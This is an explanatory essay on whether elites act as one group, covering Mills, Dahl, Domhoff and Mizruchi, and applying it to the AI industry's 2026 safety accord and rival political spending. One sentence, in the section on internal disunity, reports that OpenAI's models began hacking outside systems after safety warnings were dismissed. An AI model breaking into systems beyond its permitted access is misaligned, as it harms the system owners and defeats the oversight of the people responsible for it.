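# Are powerful institutions unified enough to respond to advanced AI, and what does that mean for influencing them?

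## What does it mean for powerful institutions to be unified?

In political science, an elite consists of people whose positions in government, business or intellectual life give them far more influence over public decisions than others have. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about whether these people act as one group or many. This matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies and governments make most of the decisions about how to build and regulate it. People who try to influence those decisions often speak of "the elites", "the industry" or "the government" as if each had a single will to change or defeat. But if the members of these groups want different things, some of them may be allies.

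Events in 2026 provide evidence both for and against unity in the AI industry. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Yet money from the industry had already funded both sides of an election that year. OpenAI's president and investors funded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a rival network, Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing a single congressional candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York primary. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, an associated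 nonprofit, though Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use that money to influence any candidate's election.

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published by the campaign-finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center on the day of the accord, treats these companies as one actor. It groups the donors as "Big AI", "an incredibly small group of corporations, executives, and investors", and adds up more than $180 million in political donations from OpenAI, Anthropic and several wealthy individuals. The total is a fair measure of how much the industry cares about politics, but a poor measure of how hard it pushes in any one direction, because Public First was founded to counter Leading the Future.

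### Aims, beliefs and action

A bloc is a set of actors that want the same outcome and act together to get it. A faction is an organised group inside a larger body, such as a party, an industry or a government, that competes with others over what that body does. Most of the accord's signatories are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models of their time. Their leaders belong to the elite whatever they do, but the companies looked like a bloc at the White House and like factions in New York.

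Calling a group united can mean that its members want the same outcome (unity of aims), agree on the facts (unity of belief), or can act together (unity of action). A group can have any one of these without the other two.

Shared aims are not enough for people to act together. Critch (2021) recalls in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* that around 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng was publicly comparing worry about human-level AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian group, thought that such AI might kill everyone. Neither side wanted a catastrophe, but they had no joint project because they disagreed about whether one was coming.

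The economist James Miller described the opposite case in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, collected in *Elites and AI* (2013). Miller imagines that the American and Chinese militaries both want superhuman AI, and both understand that rushing could produce a machine that destroys the world. If one side goes slowly, the other has a much better chance of finishing first by going quickly. If one side goes quickly, the other loses the race by going slowly. So both hurry, even though both understand the danger. Another economist, Robin Hanson, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, and perhaps they are, but the case only has to be possible to show that rivals who share a belief can still fail to cooperate.

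Institutions can act together without sharing aims or beliefs, as they do in ordinary bargaining. In the decades after the Second World War, large American companies gave unions higher wages and benefits, and in return union leaders kept the peace and restrained their own radicals. The sociologist Mark Mizruchi (2007) judges in *Power without Efficacy* that most of these business leaders would have preferred a world without unions. The arrangement lasted as long as profits held up. The White House accord is somewhat similar. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, treated the job as finished.

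Different kinds of disunity need different remedies. Better evidence of danger might have persuaded Ng, but it would not help Miller's two militaries, which already have the evidence and lack a way to trust each other. Where aims conflict, as they did between companies and unions, someone has to offer a trade.

### Why a small united group can win

In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), the political scientist Robert Dahl challenged the popular belief that "they" run things, whether "they" are old families, bankers or a party boss. He argued that a group's political effectiveness depends on both its potential for control and its potential for unity. Mizruchi puts this more simply, saying that a group must have resources and be unified to be powerful.

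A toy calculation shows how resources and unity combine. Suppose an industry has 100 units of money, staff and access, and its members split those units 60 to 40 over a bill. If opposing efforts cancel, the industry's net push is 20. Outsiders with only 30 units can outweigh that if they all side with the 40, because the two groups together have 70 units against 60. In general, if a share *s* of the resources *R* goes to the larger side, the net push is *R*(2*s* − 1), which falls to zero when the group splits evenly, however rich it is.

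Real influence does not cancel out so exactly. Companies that oppose each other on one bill may lobby together on the next, and then their influence adds up. But division also weakens a group in a way the arithmetic leaves out. A politician who makes a concession to a group wants support in return, or at least silence, and a divided group cannot promise either on behalf of all its members. Mizruchi describes roughly this situation in American business in the 2000s, when individual firms and executives had more power than at any time since the 1920s but business as a whole could not take a common position on major issues.

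Unity may not always help, however. Mizruchi notes that research on military units has found no clear link between cohesion and performance, and that the sociologist Georg Simmel argued almost a century earlier that internal conflict can make a group stronger. A group that agrees too easily may agree on a mistake. Dahl's condition is best read as a claim only about pressing a demand on others, not about performing well or choosing wisely.

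### Where unity fails, and what a group needs it for

An organisation can be divided internally. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outsider can therefore learn little from the company's signature about what its safety staff believed, or whether managers will listen to them next time.

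Unity can also fail among organisations in one country. In New York, by February 2026, a super PAC with money from AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million against Bores, while an Anthropic-backed committee was spending $450,000 to support him. Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) calls the district the first battleground for rival AI companies. Unity can fail among countries too, as in Miller's example. All six signatories of the accord are American, so even perfect compliance would not constrain developers elsewhere.

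These levels depend on each other. A government cannot credibly promise a foreign rival that its country will slow down unless it can make its own companies slow down, and a chief executive's promise to the government is only as reliable as the executive's control over the company. Unity at one level can also damage unity at another. If a country's officials and companies are united on winning a race, other countries will find it harder to reach an agreement with that country to slow the race.

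How much unity a group needs also depends on the task. Blocking a policy takes the least, because a single veto player (an actor whose consent is needed to change policy) can preserve the status quo by refusing. Enacting a policy requires every veto player to agree at the same time. Keeping a policy in force requires continuing support, because officials must keep funding and enforcing it after the public's attention has moved elsewhere.

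Mizruchi's history of American regulation includes examples of all three tasks. In 1970 and 1971 the federal government created the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration over the opposition of many leading corporations. Business could not abolish either agency afterwards, but it did stop the creation of a national consumer protection agency in 1978. It also defeated a labour bill that unions thought was nearly certain to pass, while Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, enforcement at the two existing agencies slowed drastically, even though the laws behind them were still in place.

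Business had also organised itself better by 1978, partly through the Business Roundtable, a new association of chief executives. That must explain some of its success, so we can't conclude from this that blocking is simply easier than repealing. What happened to enforcement under Reagan is more revealing, because supporters of the two agencies had won the vote and still lost much of what they had voted for.

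Which side has the easier task depends on the law already in force. Companies that want Congress to preempt state AI rules, meaning to override or forbid them through federal law, have to get a bill enacted. Their opponents only have to block it, and they can do so with allies who agree with them about little else. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reports that Public First Action, which opposes federal efforts to quash state rules, was backing the Republican Marsha Blackburn, who had opposed one such effort in Congress. The positions reverse when these opponents want a binding federal limit on AI development. They must then assemble a majority and hold it together for years, while the companies need only one veto player to block it.

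### How the question arose among people worried about AI

Concern about whether elites could handle AI predates the current AI industry. It began among people thinking about transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2013, Muehlhauser asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* whether elite decision-makers would cope without special efforts by people already focused on the danger.

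Muehlhauser set out, but did not endorse, a hopeful argument whose structure came from the researcher Carl Shulman. It has three steps: visible signals will probably come before advanced AI, elites who see them will probably take safety measures, as they did over the risk of asteroid strikes, and those measures will probably work. The chances multiply, so if each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding, all three hold only about half the time. Muehlhauser doubted every step, because the chance of no visible signals seemed to be above 10 per cent, elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and their measures would likely be insufficient. In the follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered the original question "probably not", but added that it deserved more investigation.

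The follow-up also collected other people's opinions, two of which conflict on unity. Anna Salamon, another MIRI researcher, pointed out that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so there is a strong incentive to solve the problem together. Miller drew the opposite conclusion about private investors. If the world would end whenever a horse with poor odds and a good payoff lost, a selfish gambler would bet everything on it, because the lost money would no longer matter. Both arguments start from the fact that everyone would share the same fate, but they differ on whether people treat the catastrophe as a loss to avoid or ignore it because they would not be alive to bear it.

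By late 2026 the first step of the hopeful argument had largely held. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Elites had seen signals and taken some kind of measure, though Amodei and Sacks disagreed about whether it was enough.

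Muehlhauser's question treats elites more or less as one agent that will do well or badly. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, later argued that this was a habit of the whole community around MIRI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought the community had become biased against thinking about power relations among many actors, and gave several causes. Influential members had once deliberately avoided the subject, for fear of provoking companies and states into a contest over whose values AI would serve. Outsiders who asked "whose values?" often seemed to be changing the subject from extinction, so members learned to resist the question. A much-cited essay, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", made political thinking feel dangerous. And MIRI's early technical work started from the simplest case, one AI system serving one person or group.

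In the comments, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, objected that Critch had conflated studying how conflict affects everyone's ability to get what they all want with trying to shift the balance of power. Christiano thought the community did plenty of the first, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of its work, compared with under 2 per cent of the papers at a major AI conference in 2020. He thought it avoided the second partly on purpose, because it preferred actions that benefit all sides. Critch accepted the comparison with ordinary AI researchers but thought it was the wrong one, because the people who will decide what happens with AI are unusually skilled at shifting power. He worried that a community that finds this skill distasteful will also be slow to understand it.

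## Does political science find one ruling group or many?

Elite theorists think that a small, connected group makes the most important decisions, while pluralists think that many groups compete and that different groups win on different issues. Pluralism became the more popular view in the United States. Even *Neo-Pluralism*, a class-analysis critique of it, calls it the dominant theory of power among American social scientists.

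### Mills and the power elite

The best-known case for elite theory is *The Power Elite*, by the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956). Mills argued that the heads of the largest corporations, the top military officers and a small group of political leaders around the president together made the decisions that mattered to the whole country.

Part of their unity came from changes in the institutions they ran. During the Second World War, corporate executives moved into the top of the federal government to direct the war economy, and they stayed there afterwards. The Cold War then made military needs permanent, which suited both the officers and the companies that supplied them. Mills thought professional politicians had lost the most. Congress had sunk to the "middle levels of power", below the people who made the largest decisions.

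The rest came from the people themselves. Most of them grew up in families that ranked no lower than the top third by income and occupation. They knew one another and could swap roles, so a general might end up running a company and an executive might run a government department.

Mills wrote that the three groups were "frequently in some tension" and came together only on certain points and in certain crises. He did not think they secretly governed the country as a committee. He avoided the phrase "ruling class" because it implies that whoever owns the economy also runs the government, and he wanted to leave that open.

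The elite's unity also rose and fell in Mills's history of the United States. In the first decades after independence, the same men led politics, business and local society. Between Jefferson and Lincoln, the elite was at most a loose coalition. After the Civil War, large corporations dominated a weak government, and the banker J. P. Morgan's interests alone held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. In the 1930s, farmers, unions and businesses made competing demands, which Franklin Roosevelt's administration balanced. Mills therefore accepted something close to pluralism as a description of the 1930s, but thought it was out of date by 1956.

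The weak point of Mills's book is its evidence. *Power elites after fifty years* (2009), a retrospective essay, finds a good deal of assertion in the book and very little empirical testing of its analysis as a whole. Similar origins and overlapping careers make cooperation easier, but they don't show that people cooperated. Mills himself warned readers not to infer the direction of policy merely from policymakers' backgrounds.

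### Dahl's test

Robert Dahl thought claims of this kind were too easy to protect from evidence. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If the hidden leaders turn out not to rule it either, the believer can look for others behind those. Dahl complained about this regress in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, and proposed a test that a supposed ruling elite could fail:

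1. Say exactly who belongs to the group.
2. Collect a fair sample of important decisions on which the group wanted one thing and other plausible groups wanted something else.
3. Check whether the group regularly got its way.

The second step, sampling decisions on which groups disagree, is the most important. If bankers, unions and voters all want a new bridge, its construction doesn't show who has power. The sample must also include several kinds of decision, because a group that controls a city's building plans may have no say over its schools. To count as a ruling group, a group must win regularly, because every active group wins sometimes.

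Dahl mainly criticized Mills and Floyd Hunter, a sociologist who had concluded in 1953 that a small group of business leaders dominated Atlanta. Dahl called it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither had seriously examined a range of specific cases. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, who has defended a version of Mills's theory for decades, replies that Dahl presented a disagreement about who has power as one about method.

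In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl applied the approach to New Haven, Connecticut, a highly unequal city. In 1957 its fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of its real estate by assessed value. Dahl wanted to know whether people with one advantage, such as property, also had the others, and whether the same people got their way on different kinds of decisions.

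Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and asked who had proposed each policy, who had opposed it and who got their way. The mayor was influential in several areas, but most other leaders were influential in only one. Wealthy businesspeople influenced redevelopment but had little say in schools or nominations.

Before 1840, a few families held New Haven's wealth, education, social standing, pulpits and public offices. Then industrialists took over the wealth and many of the offices, while the old families kept their social standing. Later, politicians from immigrant neighbourhoods won office because voters liked them, and used their positions to gain city jobs and influence. Dahl called the result "dispersed inequalities". People still had very unequal resources, but someone who had a lot of one resource often had little of another.

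Dahl's New Haven study became the standard answer to Hunter, and readers also took it as a model for national politics. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff re-examined the city. Legally Sociable's *"Who Governs" the city?* recounts that he used research Dahl had partly supplied and concluded that Dahl had underestimated business and overestimated the divisions among local leaders. Domhoff thought an interview-based study was bound to fail because it depended on what ambitious politicians, planners and businessmen chose to say about themselves.

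Studies of other cities have not settled the debate in Dahl's favour. Domhoff's website, Who Rules America?, compares Dahl's decisional method with the reputational method, in which informed people name the powerful, and the positional method, which is based on who holds top posts. It reports that later studies of Atlanta using the decisional and reputational methods supported Hunter, and that the methods often identified the same people elsewhere.

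Studies of these cities cannot settle Mills's claim, which was about the national government and above all war and foreign policy. A mayor's independence from local bankers is no evidence about who decides on a weapons programme. Dahl himself wrote that a researcher studying a single community could only "explore" the general question.

### Issues that never reach a decision

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a more basic problem with Dahl's test, which detects power only where people openly make decisions. A group may also be powerful because it keeps some questions from coming up at all. They called this the second face of power. The following year they used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, beliefs and procedures.

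Suppose a town depends on one large factory that pollutes its air. Nobody proposes a pollution rule, because every councillor expects the factory's owners to threaten to leave. The council votes on ten disputed matters that year, and the owners lose on seven of them. By Dahl's test they are not a ruling group. Yet they got what they most wanted without fighting for it, and a sample of votes would miss that.

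This objection brings back some of the difficulty that Dahl tried to remove. Almost any silence could be a sign of hidden power, or just as easily a sign that nobody cared. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises the concept for failing to separate covert control, in which someone deliberately suppresses an issue, from a general bias in institutions that favours some issues over others. The distinction matters for unity because covert suppression may take coordination, whereas a bias in the rules can benefit a whole class of people who have never spoken to one another.

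A researcher can still look for evidence, such as a proposal that someone drafted and then dropped after a warning, or a similar town without a dominant factory that passed a pollution rule years earlier. The objection is strong when such evidence exists. Without it, the objection gives reason for suspicion but doesn't show that anyone exercised power.

### Rivals who share rules

Mills and Dahl both tended to treat open disagreement as a sign that an elite was not united. The sociologists John Higley and Michael Burton distinguished three kinds of national elite using two features that can vary independently of policy disagreement. One is how well the members of an elite are connected, so that leaders of different factions can reach one another and the people who make decisions. The other is how far the members agree on the rules of political competition.

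In a disunited elite, the factions have few ties and little trust. Each expects the others to destroy it if they win, so each is tempted to seize power or cling to it by force. In an ideologically united elite, such as the Soviet Union's, one party or movement runs everything, and its members publicly profess a single doctrine and hide any disputes.

Factions in a consensually united elite regularly compete for office and fight over policy in public, but they have overlapping networks and accept limits on how they fight. They can tolerate losing because the winners will leave them free to try again. Higley and Burton thought that stable democracy depends on this kind of elite, which sometimes forms when warring factions negotiate a settlement.

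Under this typology, Mills and Dahl can both be partly right. Leaders can be socially connected and committed to the same basic institutions, as Mills saw, while defeating one another on particular policies, as Dahl found. A consensually united elite has unity of aims about the political system, but often not about what the system should do. Outsiders can therefore find allies within it for changing a policy, but are more likely to face united opposition if they try to change the system itself.

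### How researchers measure cohesion

Researchers can't observe most of what powerful people say to one another, so they usually measure connections instead. The most common measure is the interlocking directorate, or board tie, which exists when one person sits on the boards of two companies. For example, Domhoff reports that the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank connected it with 54 of the 69 New Haven banks and corporations in a national business directory for 1959, and with all five of the city's larger corporate law firms.

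These ties show that information and favours could pass through the network, but not what did pass through it or whether the bank's directors agreed about schools or taxes. The network also contained 416 people, 97 of whom lived in other cities, and a group that large can easily contain factions.

Counting board ties also exaggerates the importance of a few busy people. A director who sits on *k* boards connects *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of companies, so someone on two boards creates one tie and someone on five creates ten. If the director on five boards gives up two seats, seven of the ten ties disappear, although the director may have as many friends in business as before.

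Shared schooling and social background are less directly connected to political action. People who attended the same universities and belong to the same clubs probably find it easier to trust one another and arrange meetings. But classmates can become bitter opponents, and they may have learned to argue as well as to agree from their shared education.

Membership of policy-planning groups comes closer. These are foundations, think tanks and discussion groups in which executives meet experts and officials to work out positions on public questions. Many publish their positions, so researchers can compare them with what the government later did. One such comparison covered 295 foreign policy issues between 1981 and 2002. The preferences of the Council on Foreign Relations, a leading discussion group, and those of affluent citizens helped to predict the outcome, but those of business interest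 groups did not. This fits the idea that elites form policy in such groups, but it could also mean that the Council is good at judging what officials are already inclined to do.

Campaign donations are useful evidence because each one helps a particular candidate or party. If executives in one industry give to opposing candidates, they are not a bloc in that election. But a company may give to both parties to keep access to whoever wins, and donors who support rival candidates may still agree on an issue that does not divide those candidates. Donation records show which elections divide an elite, but not how much those elections matter to it.

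### The fractured-elite thesis

In his fractured-elite thesis, Mark Mizruchi argues that American big business lost the ability to act collectively after the 1970s. He accepts that business once had a leading group that could speak for more than individual firms. After the Second World War, the Committee for Economic Development, a policy group of executives that also included academics and labour leaders, wrote proposals on employment, education, civil rights and pollution. Its members sometimes supported higher taxes to pay for social programmes or restrain inflation.

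Mizruchi attributes business leaders' moderation to three outside forces rather than to generosity. The first was an active state, which regulated companies and used public spending to sustain demand for their products. The second was the unions. Because they were present throughout a core industry, they kept its prices fairly stable and prevented companies from competing destructively. The third was the large commercial banks, whose interest in the whole economy let them mediate between industries. The banks could also discipline executives who broke ranks, as they did in the late 1960s with the dealmakers James Ling and Saul Steinberg.

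Each force then weakened. Business began a campaign against regulation and unions in the 1970s, and by the early 1980s it had largely won. Union members made up 35 per cent of the workforce in the mid-1950s, 25 per cent in the early 1970s and under 12 per cent by the turn of the century. The banks declined because, as Woll (2019) explains in American Affairs, companies found other sources of funding and bank boardrooms were no longer where corporate leaders met.

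A wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s finished the process, as executives turned from the concerns of business as a whole to the short-term performance of their own firms. Useem (2015) writes in *From Classwide Coherence to Company-Focused Management and Director Engagement* that the rise of large institutional investors also pushed executives in this direction.

Business was most organised when it felt threatened, and its victory removed the opponents who had given it a reason to organise. Mizruchi therefore argues that success can divide a united group. If this is right, disunity among the powerful does not necessarily mean that anyone is defeating them.

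Evidence on board ties fits the thesis. The sociologists Johan Chu and Gerald Davis found that the network connecting American companies became more than 30 per cent less dense between 1997 and 2010, where density means the share of possible ties that exist. Their figures for the 1,500 large companies in a Standard & Poor's index are:

| | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ties per company | 7.14 | 4.98 |
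| Average number of steps between two companies | 3.21 | 4.23 |
| Companies with more than 20 ties | 62 | 1 |

The most striking change, shown in the last row, is that the old network's hubs almost vanished within ten years. These were companies whose directors could carry news and opinions across much of the economy. Chu and Davis attribute the change to boards, which had once favoured people who already held several directorships but then began to avoid them.

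That cause somewhat weakens the political reading. If boards came to think that busy directors oversee management poorly, ties would fall even if executives' political views and friendships stayed the same. The decline after 2000 also came too late to have started the fracture, which Mizruchi places in the 1970s and 1980s, though it may be one of the fracture's later effects.

The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?* argues that Mills's three groups no longer set the national agenda together, but it also cites a 2024 Pew poll in which 74 per cent of Americans said major corporations have too much power. Mizruchi's thesis is compatible with both the argument and the poll result.

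### The case for continuing dominance

Domhoff's *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or is there Continuing Corporate Dominance?* (2015) is the fullest reply. Domhoff thinks Mizruchi has misunderstood both the postwar period and the decades since, and disputes Mizruchi's account of all three forces that supposedly disciplined business.

In Domhoff's view, business had allies inside the state, so the state was not an independent check on it. From the late 1930s to the mid-1990s, most Southern Democrats in Congress often voted with most Republicans against the other Democrats. Companies supported this conservative coalition, which blocked or limited most of the employment and social benefit laws they opposed.

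Domhoff also says that companies never stopped trying to eliminate unions. He notes that in the 1930s even the moderate business leaders who helped shape the pension and unemployment provisions of the Social Security Act fought the National Labor Relations Act. They most disliked its rule that a union with majority support would represent every worker in a bargaining unit. They wanted proportional representation, which would have let companies' own employee representation schemes survive alongside unions.

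Finally, Domhoff argues that agreement on policy came mainly from the policy-planning network, which corporate leaders finance and direct, rather than from bank boards. Throughout the twentieth century, this network formulated and lobbied for policies that favoured corporations. Common opponents and time together in exclusive clubs also helped produce agreement. If Domhoff is right, the decline of the banks removed a much less important source of agreement than Mizruchi supposes.

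Domhoff accepts that business has moderate and ultraconservative wings. They differ on several issues but share the major goals, which include lower taxes on companies and on high incomes, weaker unions, freer trade and limits on social programmes. Domhoff examines disputes over taxes, health care and trade between 1990 and 2010 and finds that business still influenced policy collectively.

Domhoff counts the growing concentration of income as an indicator of corporate power, but technology or foreign competition could make incomes more unequal even if executives never cooperated. The policy disputes are more persuasive evidence because they come closer to what Dahl asked for. In these disputes, identifiable groups wanted different things and one side got its way.

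Research on networks also supports Domhoff. *The policy-planning capacity of the American corporate community* traced the ties between six long-established policy nonprofits and the 250 largest American corporations in 1935–36 and again in 2010–11. It concludes that such nonprofits connect companies with government on general issues, and that the decline of the banks is irrelevant to business's ability to formulate policy. The comparison is good evidence that this channel is old and still exists. But the two observations are 75 years apart, so they cannot show whether cohesion rose and fell in between, which is what most of the dispute is about.

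Murray and Jordan (2019), in *Sources of Continued Corporate Dominance*, use data on company boards, policy-planning organisations and corporate political behaviour to argue that a stable "inner circle" of highly connected people still organises the rest of the corporate elite. They accept that board ties have declined, but say this group now acts through the policy-planning network, which has grown. If they are right, a map of board ties alone would show a fractured elite even if its leaders had only moved their coordination to policy-planning organisations.

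Useem reports that as ties among American business leaders weakened, their ties to business leaders abroad strengthened, so cohesion may also have shifted to an international network. Useem claims only "a modicum of global coherence" for this network, but a study confined to American boards would miss it.

The dispute has continued in the journal *Sociology Compass*. Andrew Collins used three empirical examples to argue that corporate dominance is the more defensible view. In his reply, "Fractured? Yes. Reconfigured? Maybe. Unified? Unlikely", Mizruchi called the critique thoughtful and serious, but said that it rested on a misreading of the evidence for the thesis and that each example had flaws. As the title suggests, he accepts that business leaders may have found new ways to connect, but thinks it unlikely that these have restored their old unity.

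Mizruchi and Domhoff disagree partly about what a united business community should be able to do. Mizruchi asks whether it can advance a coherent agenda for its own long-term good and society's, which may require some companies to accept costs. Domhoff asks whether it can win on taxes, unions and trade, where most large companies gain from the same result. Business could fail at the first and succeed at the second, but that would not completely reconcile the two scholars, because they also disagree about historical facts, such as whether companies ever accepted unions.

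### The politics of executives and technology founders

If business leaders share interests but meet less often, knowing what they believe becomes more important. In data on 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies, average ideology moved from modestly conservative in 2001 to roughly centrist by 2022. Most of the shift came from new people taking over the posts, and less from individuals changing their minds.

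However, a group's average position is a poor guide to how divided it is. If half of a group scores −1 on a left-right scale and half scores +1, the average is zero, as it would be if everyone were a centrist, though only the divided group would struggle to agree on a candidate. The shift does undermine the assumption that executives form a solid conservative camp.

Technology founders are a clearer case of division within business. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and executives of technology companies and compared their answers with those of other groups, including campaign donors. The founders were close to Democrats in being liberal on redistribution and social questions and favouring free trade and immigration, but they unusually combined these views with opposition to much government regulation of business, particularly of employment,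 which put them close to Republicans.

So they were fairly united among themselves, but neither party nor the rest of business could be sure of their support. They might oppose other wealthy people on taxing the rich but side with them on labour law. Whether they are united with other economic elites therefore depends on the issue.

The survey is limited as evidence about the AI industry. It covered only people willing to answer political questions, and Broockman and colleagues conducted it before generative AI made a few companies politically prominent. A founder who generally dislikes regulation might still support regulating a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A single scale of support for regulation in general also would not have predicted how technology money split in the 2026 New York primary.

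### What the two sides agree on

The two traditions are closer on some facts than their slogans suggest. Dahl never denied that wealth and access are very unequal. Mills did not claim that the powerful always agree, and Domhoff finds moderate and ultraconservative wings inside the corporate elite. Murray and Jordan reject the thesis that this elite has fractured, but they accept that the network of directors linking corporate boards has shrunk.

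The two sides still disagree about whether policy-planning groups have taken over the work that banks and boards once did. To settle this, researchers would need cases in which companies at first wanted different things, discussed them within such a group, and then acted together even though they had to give something up. Better records of who attends which meetings would not be enough. The two sides also have not agreed on how to count issues that never come to a decision, and any tally of wins and losses that omits them is incomplete.

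Whether fragmentation weakens an elite is a separate question, which Mizruchi and Chu (2025) reopened in *The power of fragmented elites*. An elite may have large effects without acting together. *Taking Stock* (2026), a review of 164 empirical articles on elites published between 2000 and 2024, found that sociologists mostly portray the social changes connected with elites as unintended consequences of what elites do, and seldom as deliberate strategy.

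## Does a divided elite lose?

Mizruchi describes a popular belief that "unity begets power". His examples are protesters who chant that a united people can never be defeated, and party leaders who fear bitter primaries because they expect a divided party to do worse in the general election. The scholarly version is Dahl's claim that a group needs both unity and resources to be powerful.

Mizruchi and Chu dispute this belief as it applies to elites, and start by comparing two periods in American history. In the mid-twentieth century, large corporations were relatively united, yet the elite's economic gains were at historic lows relative to everyone else's. Big business has since become more fragmented, but the gains of its elite have reached historic highs while the average American's standard of living has stagnated.

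Economists disagree about how much the top 1 per cent's share of income has risen. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, working from tax records, put its share of pre-tax income at roughly a tenth in the 1970s and a fifth in the 2010s. Gerald Auten and David Splinter make different assumptions about income missing from tax returns and find a much smaller rise, which nearly disappears after taxes and government benefits. Even on their figures, the top share did not fall as business fragmented.

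A comparison of two periods also leaves room for other explanations. Mizruchi himself argues in *Cohesion, Power, and Fragmentation* (2014) that business became divided only after it had defeated its opponents. Its later gains might therefore be the result of a victory it won while it was still united.

Strong opponents may also explain why the elite did badly when it was united. The unions and active government that pushed executives to unite after the war probably also held down executives' share of income.

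Domhoff would deny that there is a puzzle, because he thinks the elite has been at least as unified since 1980 as before. Both sides can cite the same income trend as evidence, so it can't show which is right.

### Robust action, with and without a plan

Mizruchi and Chu take their explanation from Padgett and Ansell's (1993) study of fifteenth-century Florence, *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*. Cosimo de' Medici dominated the city's government after 1434, but he held office only for short terms and hardly ever gave a public speech. People who brought him passionate requests usually left with little more than a promise to look into the matter. Padgett and Ansell call this style of control "robust action".

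Someone who acts robustly avoids committing to any visible goal, so opponents cannot predict the next move and block it. Padgett and Ansell compare this to chess, where a strong player forces the opponent into a predictable line of play while keeping several lines open. Robust action also relies on ambiguity. Different observers could correctly see the same loan from Cosimo as business, friendship or a political favour.

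Cosimo could behave like this because of his position. Padgett and Ansell coded nine kinds of tie among Florence's leading families, including marriages, business partnerships and personal loans, and found that only the Medici connected parts of the elite that had little to do with one another. People therefore brought their requests to Cosimo, and others competed to guess what he wanted and provide it. His party formed around him without his planning it, and he realised what it could do only during a war with Milan.

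Mizruchi and Chu call the modern American case "inadvertent robust action", meaning that a fragmented elite can enjoy some of Cosimo's advantages without a leader like him. Thousands of companies and wealthy people pursue their own ends, and the resulting ambiguity protects them even if nobody designed it, because their opponents have no common plan to expose and no leader to bargain with.

The comparison with Florence has one limit. Padgett and Ansell stress that Cosimo's followers, despite their contradictory interests, were very cohesive and could sustain collective action, whereas their opponents formed a looser alliance. The Medici party's success is good evidence that a group can win without a clear common goal, but not that it can win without organisation.

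### How a disorganised elite can gain

The simplest way for a divided elite to win is by collecting separate favours. Suppose 200 companies each ask Congress for a different tax break worth $5 million a year. None needs another's help, and few have reason to object to another's request. Together they gain $1 billion a year, which costs each of 160 million taxpayers about $6. Hardly any taxpayers will hear about even one of the tax breaks, let alone organise against it.

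*The Political Role of Business Leaders* (Hersh, 2023) describes a bargain that produced favours of this kind. Companies supported congressional Republicans in resisting major social policies, and in return Republicans helped individual companies get benefits. Republican officials also told corporate leaders they would lose access if they cooperated with Democrats. Business did well on profits and taxes, but Republican officials partly directed its political activity.

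An elite can also gain when the government fails to act. The federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009 and had not changed by 2025, although prices had risen by about half. In states that had not set a higher minimum, deadlock in Congress gave employers a large real cut in the legal wage floor.

Fragmentation may also protect the powerful from blame. When the container ship *Dali* destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, one company had leased it, another operated it and a third owned it. In *Ambiguous Actorhood*, Knight and Goldstein (2026) gave survey respondents short accounts of corporate wrongdoing and varied how fragmented the company's structure was. Respondents blamed companies heavily in every version, but they blamed the main firm less when its structure was more fragmented. They did not shift that blame to the subsidiaries and suppliers, so total blame fell.

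The experiment supports one step in Mizruchi and Chu's argument, that people find it harder to hold someone responsible when they cannot tell who acted. But it was about parts of a single business, which differ from rival companies with different owners. People may also assign less blame in a survey without regulation becoming weaker. Earlier studies that Knight and Goldstein review found that the public often blames a well-known company for what its suppliers do, at least where the relationship is simple.

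Mizruchi and Chu expect their explanation to hold only under certain conditions, some of which follow from the mechanism. The members' demands must mostly be compatible. Two hundred tax breaks can coexist, but a tariff on foreign steel helps steelmakers and hurts carmakers. The existing rules must also suit the group, or become more favourable to it as they age. Finally, the group as a whole must not be under threat, because separate efforts to win favours are a poor defence against an opponent who wants to change the entire system.

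The sociologist Salvatore Babones published a comment on the paper in the same issue of Theory and Society (2025). Mizruchi and Chu titled their reply "It's a theoretical, not an empirical, piece". That description is fair. The paper suggests how a fragmented elite could prosper, but someone still has to show that fragmentation produced the American gains.

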